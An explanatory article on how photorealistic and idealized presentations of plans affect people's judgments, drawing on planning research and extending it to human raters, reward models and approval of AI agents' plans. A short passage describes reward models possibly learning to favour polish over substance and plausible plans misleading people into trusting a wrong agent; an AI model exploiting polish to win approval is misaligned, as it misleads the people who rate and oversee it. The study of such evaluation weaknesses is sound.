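# Presentation realism and human judgment of AI-generated proposals

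## What are presentation realism and feasibility, and who judges AI proposals?

Presentation realism is how closely a presentation resembles the finished thing, whether or not anyone can make it. Feasibility is whether people can carry out a proposal, and whether it would then work, within real limits of cost, time, physics and skill. People who judge a proposal see the presentation first and the result later, or never, so they can easily treat the presentation as a sign of how the result will turn out. Urban and landscape planners have studied for decades how realistic images affect these judgments, because councils vote on parks and streets that do not exist yet. People who rate answers from artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or who approve an AI system's plan before it runs, are in a similar position.

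An invented example shows the difference between presentation realism and feasibility. A city asks an AI system for two plans to narrow a busy street. The first is shown as a photorealistic evening view, with lit lamps, full-grown trees and people eating at pavement tables. Its corner is too tight for the buses on that route to turn. The second is shown as a plain line drawing from above, with a few dimensions marked. Buses can turn in this layout, and the city can afford to build it.

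The evening view has high presentation realism. For pictures, this is usually called photorealism, meaning that the image looks like a photograph. The view also has polish, which is the surface quality of any output as distinct from its content. Polish is the broader term because it also covers prose and spreadsheets, where it can take the form of fluent sentences, tidy formatting or an attractive chart.

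A presentation is accurate if it correctly shows the proposal, and the evening view may be entirely accurate. If the plan specifies a corner with a radius of four metres and the image shows exactly that, the image contains no error, even though the bus cannot get around the corner. The line drawing might misplace a lamp post and omit a tree, which would make it less accurate, but the layout would still work.

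Idealization is the choice of flattering conditions that the built result will seldom have, such as warm light, mature trees or happy crowds. Even an image that draws every kerb accurately can be idealized, for example by showing the street on the best evening of the year. MacFarlane, Stagg and colleagues (2005), in *Peering through the smoke*, list the decisions behind any computer image of a landscape: the viewpoint, the season, the weather and light, and which people, animals and vehicles appear.

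Experiments also show that an image can seem realistic without being accurate. *The Degree of Realism of GIS-Based Virtual Landscapes* (Lange, 1999) reports an experiment in which 75 people sorted 90 images of a Swiss valley by realism, on a scale from 1 to 5. Three of the images were photographs and nearly all the others were computer-generated. For the distant viewpoint, bare terrain with shading scored at most 1.84. The same terrain with a sharp aerial photograph draped over it scored up to 4.31, close to the real photograph's 4.75. In the close-up scene, some images left out existing buildings. Only raters who had training in planning or a related field and also lived or worked in the area marked those images down significantly. The other raters seem to have found the scene about as realistic without the buildings. Lange did not ask the raters to judge a proposal, so the experiment has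 no bearing on feasibility.

*What you see is not always what you get* (Downes and Lange, 2015) compares images of twelve projects with photographs of the finished sites. It repeats a warning that software can produce highly realistic pictures from inaccurate data. Even a picture based on accurate data can't establish that a plan is feasible, because feasibility depends on the world as well as the plan. For example, to judge whether buses can get around a planned street corner, someone has to know how long the buses are.

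### Response equivalence

People made images of unbuilt places long before researchers studied such images. Downes and Lange credit the English landscape designer Humphry Repton (1752–1818) with the first systematic before-and-after views. The Morgan Library & Museum's *Humphry Repton's Red Books* (2010) describes these as watercolours, some with hinged or sliding overlays, in albums for wealthy clients. Beresford (2019), in *The art of concealment and the concealment of art*, writes that the pictures gave owners the confidence to make changes that might otherwise have made them nervous. George Carter, in Country Life, notes the "seductive effect" of showing a scheme in its maturity, an early example of idealization. Scale models and film followed in the twentieth century, and then computer rendering, which faster processors and readily available software have made common.

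Planners had good reason to want realism, because a plain drawing that only engineers can read is of little use to a lay judge. Bosselmann (1984), in *The Berkeley Environmental Simulation Laboratory*, recalls presenting a new town in Germany to council members with coloured diagrams of land use, traffic circulation and open space. The members admitted they could not tell from these what the place would look like, so Bosselmann drew a sequence of perspective views to show what a drive or walk through the town would be like. The line drawing of the narrowed street may be just as hard for lay judges to read as those diagrams were.

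Planners' standard for such images is response equivalence, meaning that people react to the picture as they would to the real place. Downes and Lange take the idea from Donald Appleyard, a planning researcher at Berkeley. For example, an image of a street meets the standard if a council member finds the rendered street as pleasant as they would find the built one, whatever technique was used. Photorealism can help achieve response equivalence but doesn't guarantee it.

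Checking the standard directly requires visiting the real place, which doesn't exist until long after the vote. Researchers therefore test a technique on places people can already visit, then trust it for places they cannot. Appleyard and the psychologist Kenneth Craik did this in the 1970s. They made a film by moving a tiny lens through a scale model of an existing site in Marin County, California. Bosselmann writes that the film's purpose was to validate the simulator as a research tool. *The Berkeley Environmental Simulation Laboratory* (Appleyard, Craik and Klapp, 1973) dealt with the laboratory's use in environmental impact assessment, which always concerns a future site.

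Each presentation technique has to be validated separately before it can be trusted in this way. Sheppard (1982), in *Predictive Landscape Portrayals*, reviewed the early studies and found that people's responses to images sometimes matched their responses to the real places closely and sometimes did not. An image can be validated by comparing these responses or by checking how accurately it replicates the visible properties of the place, but few researchers had tried the accuracy check. Sheppard thought the crucial step was to connect the two methods, so that planners could use an image's measurable properties to estimate, before construction, whether people's responses to it would match their responses to the built project.

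Both checks assume the place will be built. Suppose the evening view met the standard perfectly, and residents would enjoy the built street exactly as much as they enjoy the picture. The buses still could not turn, so the city would either abandon the plan or widen the corner and build a different street. An image can therefore pass the planners' classic test by accurately conveying how a place would feel, even if nobody can build it.

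### Where people judge AI output

Human judgment enters AI at three points: when developers train a system, when evaluators score it, and when a user approves its plan.

Developers collect human feedback, meaning people's ratings or choices, to train or select AI systems. Typically a rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers ask for choices because, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains, people are often better at choosing between two responses than at writing a full one themselves. But in the case of the street, a rater who could not have designed either layout may also be unable to see what is wrong with one of them.

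People cannot rate every answer that a system produces during training. Developers therefore train a reward model, a second model that predicts human feedback and whose scores then train the first. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) calls such models proxies for humans, and notes that the preferences behind them can also come from language models. The usual form, as *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives it, is

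P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here x is the request, y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, and r is the score the reward model gives an answer. The left side is the probability that a person prefers y₁. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference between the scores into that probability. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for y₁ gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Training adjusts r until these probabilities fit the raters' choices.

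The formula has no term for the rater's reason. One rater may choose the evening view for its lamps, and another may choose a layout after measuring the turning circle, but the data record only their preferences. If raters tend to favour polished proposals, the reward model can learn to score polish highly, and further training against that score may then increase the bias.

However, Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the method as now just one part of post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. Another part is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers use where they can check an answer, as in much of mathematics. A proposal for a street can't be checked this way unless somebody writes a program to do it, such as one that drives a simulated bus round the corner, and even that program wouldn't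 measure whether residents will like the result. Developers also want some of the polish, and a rater who prefers the clearer of two correct answers has made no mistake. Lambert writes that tuning on preferences is largely about style, along with subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

Evaluation uses the same kind of choice to compare systems. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, users choose between the answers of two anonymous models. A mistaken preference distorts the comparison and may mislead people who choose a system by its rank. It doesn't directly change any system, but a developer who wants a high rank has a reason to build whatever voters reward.

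Approval comes closest to the council's vote. An AI agent, a system that can take actions such as booking a flight, writes out the steps it plans to take, and a person accepts, edits or rejects them before the agent acts. Participants in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) rated their trust in plans from several automated planners, and for some of the planners also accepted or rejected the plan. They then saw the plan's consequences, which someone approving a real plan learns too late.

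In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) studied approval with 248 people and six everyday tasks, including flight bookings and credit card payments. An agent drafted a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation, with varying levels of human involvement at each stage. The researchers wanted calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how well the system performs. Without it, people over-rely on a system that is wrong or worse than they are, or under-rely on one that would have done better. Involving people in planning and execution could fix imperfect plans, but it did not calibrate their trust. The researchers suggest that one reason may be that plausible plans misled people into trusting an agent that was wrong.

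That is direct and suggestive evidence about people judging AI plans, but it does not isolate the effect of polish. He and colleagues varied how much people took part, and a plan can be plausible because its steps make sense as well as because it reads smoothly.

### A bonus for polish and a loss of discrimination

A more realistic or polished presentation could harm judgment in two ways. It could lead judges to rate a proposal higher when its feasibility is unchanged, and it could make them worse at telling feasible proposals from infeasible ones. Either can happen without the other.

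A researcher can hold feasibility fixed by showing the same plan in two forms. The street example doesn't isolate the effect of presentation, because the evening view and the line drawing also show different layouts. A proper test would need four items, with the workable and unworkable layouts each shown as a drawing and as an evening view. The table gives invented average scores out of ten from two imaginary panels of judges.

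| | Workable, plain | Unworkable, plain | Workable, polished | Unworkable, polished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel that gives a bonus for polish | 7 | 4 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| Panel that loses discrimination | 7 | 4 | 5.75 | 5.25 |

The panel that gives a bonus adds 1.5 points to any polished proposal. It still scores the workable layout three points higher when both layouts are shown as drawings or both as evening views, so it can still tell them apart. But if the city sets a pass mark of 5, the bonus lets the unworkable layout pass when it is shown as an evening view. Mixing formats can also distort the ranking, since a bonus of more than three points would put the unworkable evening view ahead of the workable drawing.

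The panel that loses discrimination scores workable and unworkable plans three points apart when it sees drawings, but only half a point apart when it sees evening views. It gives no bonus for polish. Its average is 5.5 for both formats, so a researcher who compared only the averages would report that polish had no effect. Individual judges vary, and with so small a gap their ordinary disagreement could often rank an unworkable plan above a workable one.

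If polish adds a constant bonus to scores, giving every proposal the same finish cancels the bonus in a comparison, and an analyst who knows its size can subtract it. Neither step helps if polish makes a panel worse at telling good plans from bad, because its scores largely no longer reflect the difference. Giving every plan the same high polish could even do harm, since that panel judges highly polished plans worst.

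The two harms also require different evidence. Researchers can measure a bonus without knowing which plans would work, as long as they show the same plan both ways. To measure discrimination, they need to know which plans are feasible. For a street or an AI system's research proposal, that can require an engineer's analysis or an actual trial. Evidence that evening views sway people who judge streets is a reason to look for the same effect in people who rate AI answers, but it does not establish that the effect exists there.

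## Do realistic images change what people think of a plan?

Realistic images can raise support for a plan, but the effect is modest and part of it comes from having any picture at all. In two surveys of about 3,000 Americans, people who saw photorealistic images of a proposed transport policy supported it more than people who saw cartoons or read a description. In smaller studies of landscapes and city models, some changes in presentation altered people's choices, others made no measurable difference, and realism sometimes helped people understand what a plan contained.

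### A transport bill in words, cartoons and photorealistic images

For *AI-generated visuals of car-free US cities help improve support for sustainable policies* (2024), Dubey, Hardy and colleagues invented a transport bill with three proposals: more investment in public transport, wider and better pavements, and dedicated bus and bike lanes on major roads. They worded it to be ambitious and antagonistic because real proposals of this kind often become polarizing. After reading each proposal, participants saw a "before" picture of a well-known American street, such as I-35 in Austin, Texas, and then an "after" screen.

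The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of the "after" screen. The text version briefly described the outcome. The cartoon version illustrated the general idea. The photorealistic version showed the same street redesigned. The researchers made this image by having the AI image generator DALL-E 2 repaint parts of the original, and they did not tell participants that AI had made it. Participants then rated their support for the bill from 1 to 10, said whether they would sign a petition for it, and gave their party affiliation. The survey took about two minutes and paid 50 cents.

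For Study 1, the researchers recruited 1,529 people and analysed responses from 1,486, excluding anyone who failed an attention check or spent less than four seconds reading the bill. They analysed responses from another 1,545 people in Study 2, which used new images from a different generator and added two questions. The table gives average ratings out of ten, except for the petition.

| | Text | Cartoon | Photorealistic image |
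|---|---|---|---|
| Support, all participants (Study 1) | 5.4 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Support, Republicans (Study 1) | 3.7 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| Republicans willing to sign a petition (Study 1) | 17.6% | 16.7% | 32.5% |
| How well the screens helped people imagine the outcome (Study 2) | 7.0 | 6.6 | 8.4 |
| How much the bill would improve people's own lives (Study 2) | 5.2 | 5.4 | 6.0 |

In Study 1, average support was one point higher with photorealistic images than with text, and 0.6 points higher with cartoons than with text. Photorealistic images therefore added only 0.4 points over cartoons (p = 0.036). If the type of picture made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance in about one in 28 experiments.

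Individual ratings varied far more than the group averages, with a standard deviation of about three points. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random person who saw the photorealistic images would give a higher rating than a random person who saw the cartoons about 54% of the time. The size of the 0.4-point effect is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 0.8.

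The split between 0.6 points for a picture and 0.4 for photorealism may partly reflect political differences between the groups. Republicans, who liked the bill much less than other participants, made up 20% of the text group, 15% of the cartoon group and 17% of the photorealistic group. If each group had the same share of Republicans, both differences would be about half a point. This rough calculation, based on rounded averages, suggests that replacing cartoons with photorealistic images may have had about as much effect as adding cartoons to the text.

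Among the 257 Republicans, support was slightly lower with cartoons than with text, and more than a point higher with photorealistic images than with either. The petition answers followed the same pattern. Of the 83 Republicans who saw photorealistic images, 27 said they would sign, against 18 of the 102 who read text and 12 of the 72 who saw cartoons. In a commentary in the same journal, *Visualizing greener cities*, Metze and Rojas-Padilla (2024) write that simple illustrations also raised Republican support, but the averages contradict this.

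Dubey and colleagues found smaller differences among Democrats and Independents than among Republicans. PetaPixel's *People Support Car Bans When Shown AI Images* (2024) gives the Democrats' average as 7.5 with photorealistic images and 6.7 with text or cartoons. That is still a gain of 0.8 points, and the sample included so few Republicans that it's hard to be sure they responded more strongly. In Study 2 the Republican pattern was similar, but not all of the differences were statistically significant.

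Study 2 is the better evidence for the overall effect because the researchers registered their analysis plan before collecting the data, and the main result held up with a different set of images. Participants who saw the photorealistic images also gave the highest ratings for how well they could imagine the outcome and how much the bill would improve their lives. This fits the researchers' explanation that the images work by helping people imagine life under the policy, but it doesn't prove it, since people who like what an image shows may call it helpful for that reason.

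The cartoons were a poor substitute for a plain but informative drawing. Their imagination rating was 6.6, below the 7.0 for text, so they apparently helped people imagine the result less than a sentence did. They also illustrated a general idea, while the photorealistic images showed a particular street after the change. Comparing those images with a perspective sketch of the same street, with the same trees and bus lanes, would be a much fairer test of photorealism.

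The AI images and the cartoons also differed in content. One of the AI images of Austin shows flowers, pedestrians and cyclists along the street, so some of the effect may come from idealizing the street. Dubey and colleagues checked that the cartoons and the AI images were similarly colourful, but acknowledge that other differences could have influenced the ratings. Metze and Rojas-Padilla ask whether the colours, the composition, the people, the realism or the story in the images was responsible. The experiment can't separate these, so the 0.4 points are the combined effect of everything that distinguished the AI images from the cartoons.

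### Support for the bill and belief that it would work

Even if photorealism alone caused the extra support, that support might not be a mistake. Someone who has only seen a street full of traffic may underestimate how pleasant it would be without cars, and a realistic image could correct that. The image misleads only if the policy would not produce such a street. Nobody can check this for an invented bill, and DALL-E 2 did not use a budget or an engineering survey to make the image.

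It is also unclear how much participants knew about the bill's cost. The paper's summary of the bill lists the three proposals without a price. Walsh's article for MIT's business school, *Sustainable policies get a boost from AI-generated visuals*, describes the bill as a $500 billion investment. PetaPixel gives $500 million, which is probably a mistake, since the same article says the bill would replace half of all car lanes in the United States.

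All three groups read the same bill, so any price it included was the same for all of them, and the experiment can't show whether images make people pay less attention to cost. The researchers also didn't ask participants whether the money would be enough to build the streets in the images. A participant who loved the idea could rate the bill 9 out of 10 and still expect the money to run out after a few miles of bus lane.

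The effect on real decisions is also unknown. The participants were not a representative sample of Americans, and they only said they would sign a petition, which is easier than signing one. Rachit Dubey, the lead researcher, told Walsh that the images moved people "a little bit" and that a small shift could still decide whether a petition succeeds. The team planned to run a field experiment next, with real petitions or votes.

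### Do ratings stay the same at different levels of realism?

Average support for proposals can rise even if people still rank them the same way. *Representational Validity of Landscape Visualizations* (Daniel and Meitner, 2001) tested something closer to ranking. Separate groups rated the scenic beauty of the same forest scenes, with each group seeing them at one of four levels of graphical realism. The correlations between the groups' ratings were very low.

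A correlation shows whether scenes that score high at one level of realism also score high at another. Suppose people who see photographs give three forest scenes average ratings of 4, 6 and 8. If people who see a simplified version give them 5, 7 and 9, the correlation is perfect, even though every rating is a point higher. If they instead give 5, 8 and 5, the overall average is 6, the same as for the photographs, but the correlation is zero, so their ratings don't help predict which scene the other group liked best.

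Low correlations are therefore evidence that some of the responses were invalid, meaning that they did not match how people would respond to the real forest. If ratings at two levels of realism both tracked responses to the real place, they would have to track each other. Write a and b for the correlations of the two sets of ratings with responses to the real place. The correlation r between the two sets then has a minimum:

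r ≥ ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If two sets of ratings each have a correlation of 0.9 with how people would respond to the forest, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.62. Two sets with a very low correlation therefore can't both predict that response well.

But Daniel and Meitner's result doesn't show that realism made people rate the scenes higher. A bias in one direction would shift the average ratings but could leave the correlations unchanged. The result is closer to the loss of discrimination described earlier, though not identical, because scenic beauty has no engineer's answer to check ratings against.

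Noisy ratings can also lower a correlation. If people in a group disagree widely, their average will partly reflect who happened to take part. Palmer and Hoffman (2001), in *Rating reliability and representation validity in scenic landscape assessments*, reviewed earlier research and found that relatively few studies reported how reliable their ratings were, or how valid photographs were as substitutes for landscapes. Those that did gave some cause for concern. The concern about photographs extends to photorealistic images, because an image that looks exactly like a photograph can be no better a substitute for the real place than the photograph would be.

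Wergles and Muhar (2009), in *The role of computer visualization in the communication of urban design*, compared viewers' responses to visualizations with responses during on-site visits. This is a more direct test of response equivalence, but it only works for designs that have been built.

### Changes that made little or no difference

Some changes in presentation do not affect what people prefer. *Preparing 3D Point Clouds as Stimuli for Landscape Preference Studies* (Wissen Hayek, Spielhofer and Grêt-Regamey, 2019) reports several small tests that preceded a larger experiment on renewable energy in Swiss landscapes. The researchers built highly realistic scenes from laser scans, then varied the presentation.

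In one test, 62 people watched short videos of an alpine tourist area with and without wind turbines, some in summer and others in winter. The turbines affected how people rated the landscape. The season made no significant difference to ratings of the landscape with turbines, although people tended slightly to prefer turbines in winter.

In another test, 74 students chose between pairs of landscapes. Some saw moving scenes and others saw still images, and the pairs appeared either side by side or one after the other. Neither difference significantly affected which landscapes the students chose, but both affected their emotional responses, which the researchers measured by the electrical conductance of their skin.

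The researchers also compared a virtual reality headset with a panoramic projection, using 31 students. The headset gave a significantly stronger feeling of being present in the scene. The median rating for the landscape's beauty was also higher with the headset, at 4.5 against 4, and the researchers thought the feeling of presence might have influenced it. Planners who immerse people in a proposal may therefore also change how beautiful they find it.

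These null results count against the idea that every vivid or lifelike feature sways people. They are weaker evidence about photorealism, because all the scenes were highly realistic. The groups were also too small to rule out an effect like the one in the transport survey. If ratings varied as much as they did in that survey, an 80% chance of detecting a 0.4-point difference between pictures would require about 900 people per group. Dubey and colleagues had about 490 per group in Study 1, so their own experiment could easily have missed a difference that small.

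### When realism helps people understand a plan

Recent experiments give some support to the experience of the German council members who couldn't picture a new town from coloured diagrams and needed a more realistic view. Herman, Plačková and colleagues (2025) made two kinds of interactive 3D model of a district in central Brno, Czechia, for *Appearances can be deceiving*. One was symbolised, with colours and a legend to show what each building or area was for. The other was photorealistic, with textured surfaces, vegetation, cars and benches. Each model had one version showing the present district and another simulating future changes.

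A hundred people used both models to identify the main use of four marked areas and then pick the location with the greatest change. Their accuracy hardly differed between the models. They identified an area's use correctly 90.5% of the time with the symbolised model and 87.25% with the photorealistic one, and found the greatest change 64% and 63% of the time, respectively.

Participants' opinions of the two models differed much more. The photorealistic model was preferred by 69%, and 55% thought it better for understanding the environment, but 75% considered the symbolised model more informative. Many participants must therefore have preferred the look of one model while recognizing that the other was more informative. This is a counterexample to the idea that people simply mistake an attractive display for an informative one.

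Realism may have helped some people more than others, though the numbers are small. Of the 38 laypeople, 26 found the greatest change with the photorealistic model and 24 with the symbolised one. Of the 62 people with cartographic knowledge, 37 found it with the photorealistic model and 40 with the symbolised one. Women gave more correct answers with the photorealistic model (25 against 20), while men gave fewer (38 against 44).

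Near-equal accuracy in this experiment doesn't establish that the two kinds of model are equally good in general, because the design could have favoured either one. Everyone used the symbolised model first, so practice may have helped them with the photorealistic one, and the researchers accepted two answers to one of the photorealistic questions. But the symbolised model had a legend that explained the uses people had to identify.

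The results of earlier experiments reviewed by Herman and colleagues also conflict, partly because participants did different tasks. Chassin and colleagues (2022) found that people estimated building heights faster when the model had no surface textures. Doula and colleagues (2022) found that more detailed models helped people identify landmarks. Onyimbi, Koeva and Flacke (2018) compared formats for public planning and found that people were more accurate with realistic 3D models than with 2D maps and plans. A council could need a plain model to discuss the height of a tower and a detailed one to help residents find their own street.

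In *Towards evaluating the effects of visualization and task types*, Lobriza-Kalt, Gürçınar and colleagues (2026) varied the viewpoint instead of photorealism. They showed 40 people, mostly students with little or no planning experience, an invented city as a flat plan, from above at an angle, and from street level. One task was to estimate the walking distance between two points. With the flat plan, 80% of estimates were within about 11 metres of the true distance. The share fell to 30% with the angled view and 20% with the street-level view, where half of the estimates were off by more than 50 metres.

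That result matters for judging feasibility, because many physical limits are distances. A resident checking whether a bus has room to turn would probably do better with a dimensioned plan than with a lifelike view from the pavement. But one participant said it was difficult to imagine the playground from the flat plan. For a park redesign, votes based on the flat plan were evenly split, with 5% of people undecided. With the angled view, 75% chose the same proposal and nobody was undecided.

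For the park, 11 of the 40 participants chose differently in the two views, and for the playground 9 did. The trees may explain part of this. Both views of the park had the same number of trees, but participants who saw the angled view commented on the shade, and the researchers had switched off the shadows in the flat plan. A picture can thus draw people's attention to a real benefit of a design, and the person who prepares the picture chooses which benefits it highlights.

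The participants also chose a site for a new skyscraper in each of two neighbourhoods. They compared the angled view with the flat plan and street-level view shown together. In one neighbourhood only 4 people changed their choice, apparently because one site already stood among high-rises and looked suitable in both formats. In the other neighbourhood, where no site stood out so clearly, 17 people changed. Lobriza-Kalt and colleagues conclude that the format matters less when one option is clearly better or when both formats make the relevant information equally easy to see.

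None of these choices had a correct answer, so the changes show that format influenced decisions, but not which format led to better ones. Even the 75% agreement on the park could come from better understanding or from a shared preference for shade. Some people also change their minds when asked again, so the format may not have caused every change.

Participants seemed to notice that the flat plan was good for estimating distances. It was already the most popular format for this before the tasks, and its share rose by ten percentage points afterwards, although nobody had told participants how accurate their answers were. For choosing sites and designs, preferences moved strongly towards the angled view.

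### Judgments of feasibility

Between them, these researchers measured how much people liked an image or a landscape, whether they supported a policy, which design they chose and how well they understood a plan. Trust has had less attention. Van Dooren, Boon and colleagues (2022) registered a study, *Visual renderings of infrastructure*, of how visualizations of planned infrastructure affect citizens' evaluation of the projects and their trust, but only the registration appears to be public. None of the experiments tested whether photorealistic images, compared with plain ones, change how likely people think a proposal is to be built or to work.

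The nearest evidence comes from ten wind and solar energy experts who reviewed renderings for Wissen Hayek and colleagues. One rendering showed a wind farm laid out to produce as much energy as possible. The turbine spacing was technically correct, but the experts judged the layout unrealistic because the turbines looked too close together. The image's high realism seems to have caused this reaction, but the experts didn't review a plain version, so they might have objected to the same layout on a map.

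Detailed images may also make people too sure of what they will get. Herman and colleagues cite Judge and Harrie (2020), who warn that a finished development can differ considerably from its 3D visualization, and that a high level of detail strengthens the false impression. Their warning concerns how accurate the images are rather than whether the plan is feasible.

Researchers could test this by adding a question to the transport survey about how likely the street is to look like the image ten years after the bill passes. If photorealistic images raised support but did not change these estimates, they would be making people want the policy more without making it seem easier to carry out. If the estimates rose too, people would be treating the image as evidence that the plan could succeed. To also measure how well people distinguish workable designs from unworkable ones, the survey would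 need to include some streets that engineers knew to be unworkable.

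## How do flattering light, people and viewpoints mislead, and what rules limit them?

Pictures of planned places usually show dry, bright days, leafy trees and tidy streets. Researchers have documented these choices by comparing pictures with finished projects, but they have rarely measured how each choice affects viewers' judgment. In the clearest case, wide panoramas made proposed wind turbines look too small, and Scottish guidance now calls for larger prints to compensate. Planning rules mostly cover accuracy and viewpoints, so developers are fairly free to choose the mood of their pictures.

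### Twelve projects before and after construction

Downes and Lange chose twelve projects in Sheffield and Dublin, including a suburban park, a play space, university buildings and a waterside plaza. All had opened since 2005, and none had major design changes after the public saw the visualizations. The researchers collected 28 of these images, between one and six per project. They left out bird's-eye views because the public can rarely see a site from above.

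Published photographs of the finished sites didn't match the viewpoints in the visualizations, so the researchers took new ones during one week in August 2010. They lined up the camera using fixed features such as a main building, a lamp post or a roof line. They then laid a transparent copy of each photograph over the visualization on a computer to find the closest match.

They then compared each pair by "object mapping", tracing the outlines of the main elements in both pictures, with a different colour for each type, such as structures or vegetation. A reader can see at a glance what has moved, changed size or disappeared. Written notes covered what outlines can't show, such as weather and materials.

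The notes on Father Collins Park in Dublin illustrate the results. A wind turbine was a very different size in the image than on site. The image left out lamps, bins and electrical boxes, and gave the dark paving a shine that the real paving lacks. Its viewpoint was in the water. But not every error flattered the design. The image showed only a few reeds, while the thick reeds on the real site soften the promenade's hard concrete edges.

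The researchers studied only twelve projects in two cities, which they chose partly for convenience. They didn't count most of the mismatches they described, so their results can't show, for example, what share of images leave out traffic. They found no direct relationship between an image's style and its accuracy, but they could easily have missed one in a sample this small. They also didn't show the pairs to residents or councillors, so the effects on viewers they describe are their own professional judgments. Because every project had been built, the sample could not include a plan that proved infeasible.

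### Light, weather and season

All 28 visualizations showed dry weather, and most showed sunshine. Foliage and clothing usually suggested late spring or summer. The photographs can't show how far these conditions depart from a typical day, because they come from a single week in August. Local weather records would be a better comparison.

Artists choose this light deliberately. In *Rendering Affective Atmospheres*, Mélix and Christmann (2022) collected 687 renderings of Hudson Yards, a huge development in New York, and Eko Atlantic, a planned city off the coast of Lagos. They also interviewed four rendering artists, two of whom had worked on Hudson Yards. One artist said their team tries to make reflections very real, but will "push it to the best-case scenario".

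In one rendering of Hudson Yards, the new glass towers reflect the sky and the older buildings around them. Mélix and Christmann argue that this reflected light ties the towers into the existing city and makes the project look feasible, even finished. That would link idealization directly to judgments of feasibility, but it is their interpretation, and they did not ask viewers how they saw the picture. Such pictures reveal little about what will be built. The renderings of Hudson Yards and Eko Atlantic used similar types of image, yet developers completed the first phase of Hudson Yards and had built little of what the Eko Atlantic renderings showed.

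Developers don't always want the most flattering light. The artist who spoke of the "best-case scenario" also told the researchers that, over the previous five to ten years, clients had come to prefer more realistic images because they didn't want buyers to be disappointed when they visited.

Very few controlled experiments vary only the light. *An Experiment in Virtual Reality to Measure Daylight-Driven Interest* comes close. Participants wearing a headset viewed rendered architectural scenes from a fixed position, and their ratings of visual interest varied with both the sky and the direction of view. However, they were not judging a proposal, and a dramatic sky can make a scene more interesting without making anyone want it built. In the Swiss test described earlier, changing summer to winter made no significant difference to ratings of a landscape with wind turbines.

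So there has been little testing of how idealized light affects approval of plans. It would be easy to run a basic experiment that shows one group a street in evening sun and another group the same street in drizzle, then asks both whether the city should build it and whether it would work.

### Planting, people and clutter

Downes and Lange found that artists usually drew proposed trees in full leaf, and sometimes as more mature than the trees on site. Some of the difference in maturity may be because the photographs were taken at most about five years after completion, so the trees had had little time to grow. But clients often cut planting when money runs short, so drawing a row of grown trees can mean assuming a budget as well as flattering the design. Artists often left out existing trees, apparently to open up the view of a new building.

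According to Downes and Lange, people added to the foreground draw the viewer into the scene, and the size of the crowd suggests how popular the place will be. In *False Friendliness* (Halbur and Haugh, 2010), Brent Toderian, then Vancouver's planning director, called such crowds "wishful thinking" and compared them to a photograph of a hamburger that looks better than the real one. He thought experienced reviewers discount them, but cities with less rigorous planning could be fooled.

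People in a picture also provide information. Tomasz Biernacki, who makes renderings, told Halbur and Haugh that he needs figures to show scale, but that viewers look at the figures' eyes first and may pay less attention to the building. He therefore blurs the figures or turns them away from the viewer. Repton added animals for a similar reason two centuries ago, because cows, unlike trees, are consistent enough in size to indicate distance. These are all practitioners' observations, and nobody in these sources measured whether adding a crowd to a picture wins votes.

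Artists were most likely to leave out street furniture such as railings, traffic lights, signs, bins and security cameras. At Jessop West, a university building in Sheffield, they also removed the tram power lines. Images of Chimney Park, a play space beside a street in Dublin, showed no traffic, which could mislead a parent who wants to know whether the place is safe. Artists leave things out partly because a scene with fewer objects takes less time to make. But one artist told Mélix and Christmann that most of a client's influence lies in "what's not shown", because clients don't want people to discuss it.

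Lange's Swiss experiment gives some measured evidence that viewers miss omissions, since only trained raters who knew the area rated the scenes with missing buildings significantly lower. Two Swedish landscape architecture students had a similar experience with renderings from four winning competition entries, described in *Säljande overklighet* ("Selling Unreality") (Anderson and Jörgensen, 2015). They expected exaggerated decoration but mainly found other departures from reality that were hard to spot at first.

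### Viewpoints and the size of wind turbines

A high viewpoint shows more of a site because foreground objects hide less of it, but it can distort the sense of scale. Downes and Lange found viewpoints in water, among plants and in the middle of busy roads, where few people would stop to look. They considered views from about eye level the most representative.

Wide panoramas cause a different problem, which comes from fitting a broad view onto a sheet of paper. An object's height on a print is approximately

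h = v × H / d

where H is the object's real height, d is its distance from the camera, and v is the distance from which the print has the correct perspective. The Landscape Institute's *Visual Representation of Development Proposals* (2019), written for planners and landscape professionals in the UK, takes as its reference a photograph from a standard 50 mm lens, printed 390 mm wide. For that print, v is 542 mm, or about arm's length. The table applies the formula to a turbine 150 metres tall and 5 kilometres away.

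| Width of the view on a 390 mm print | Height of the turbine on paper |
|---|---|
| 90° (panorama) | 7 mm |
| 39.6° (standard lens) | 16 mm |
| 27° (standard lens, cropped and enlarged to 150%) | 24 mm |

The turbine is less than half as tall on the panorama as on the standard photograph. The panorama may still be accurate, with each turbine in the right place and in proportion to the hills. But a viewer would have to hold it about 25 centimetres away to see it at the correct scale, and most people hold a print at arm's length. Downes and Lange cite a 2010 newspaper report of allegations that developer-commissioned images of several Scottish wind farms had misrepresented the turbines.

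The Landscape Institute reports that even with corrected geometry, the standard print makes distant turbines look smaller than they do in reality, partly because a camera has one lens and people look with two eyes. After about a decade of research in Scotland, specialists broadly agreed that enlarging the print to 150% gives most viewers a better impression of scale. Scottish Natural Heritage, the public body that advised on the country's landscapes, adopted the enlargement in its wind-farm guidance, in effect putting response equivalence ahead of mathematically correct perspective.

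The larger print shows less of the surroundings on the same sheet, and it may exaggerate the size of buildings in narrow streets. When the Landscape Institute's working group tested prints in several cities, an enlargement about halfway between 100% and 150% seemed to match reality better.

### Sheppard's code of ethics

Sheppard proposed an interim code of ethics for landscape visualization in 2001. Downes and Lange list its six principles: accuracy, representativeness, visual clarity, interest, legitimacy and access to visual information.

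Accuracy requires a picture to match the place's expected appearance as closely as the data allow. Representativeness requires the preparer to show typical or important viewpoints and conditions. The image of Father Collins Park from the water would be unrepresentative even if every object in it were correct. Visual clarity means that viewers can make out what the picture contains.

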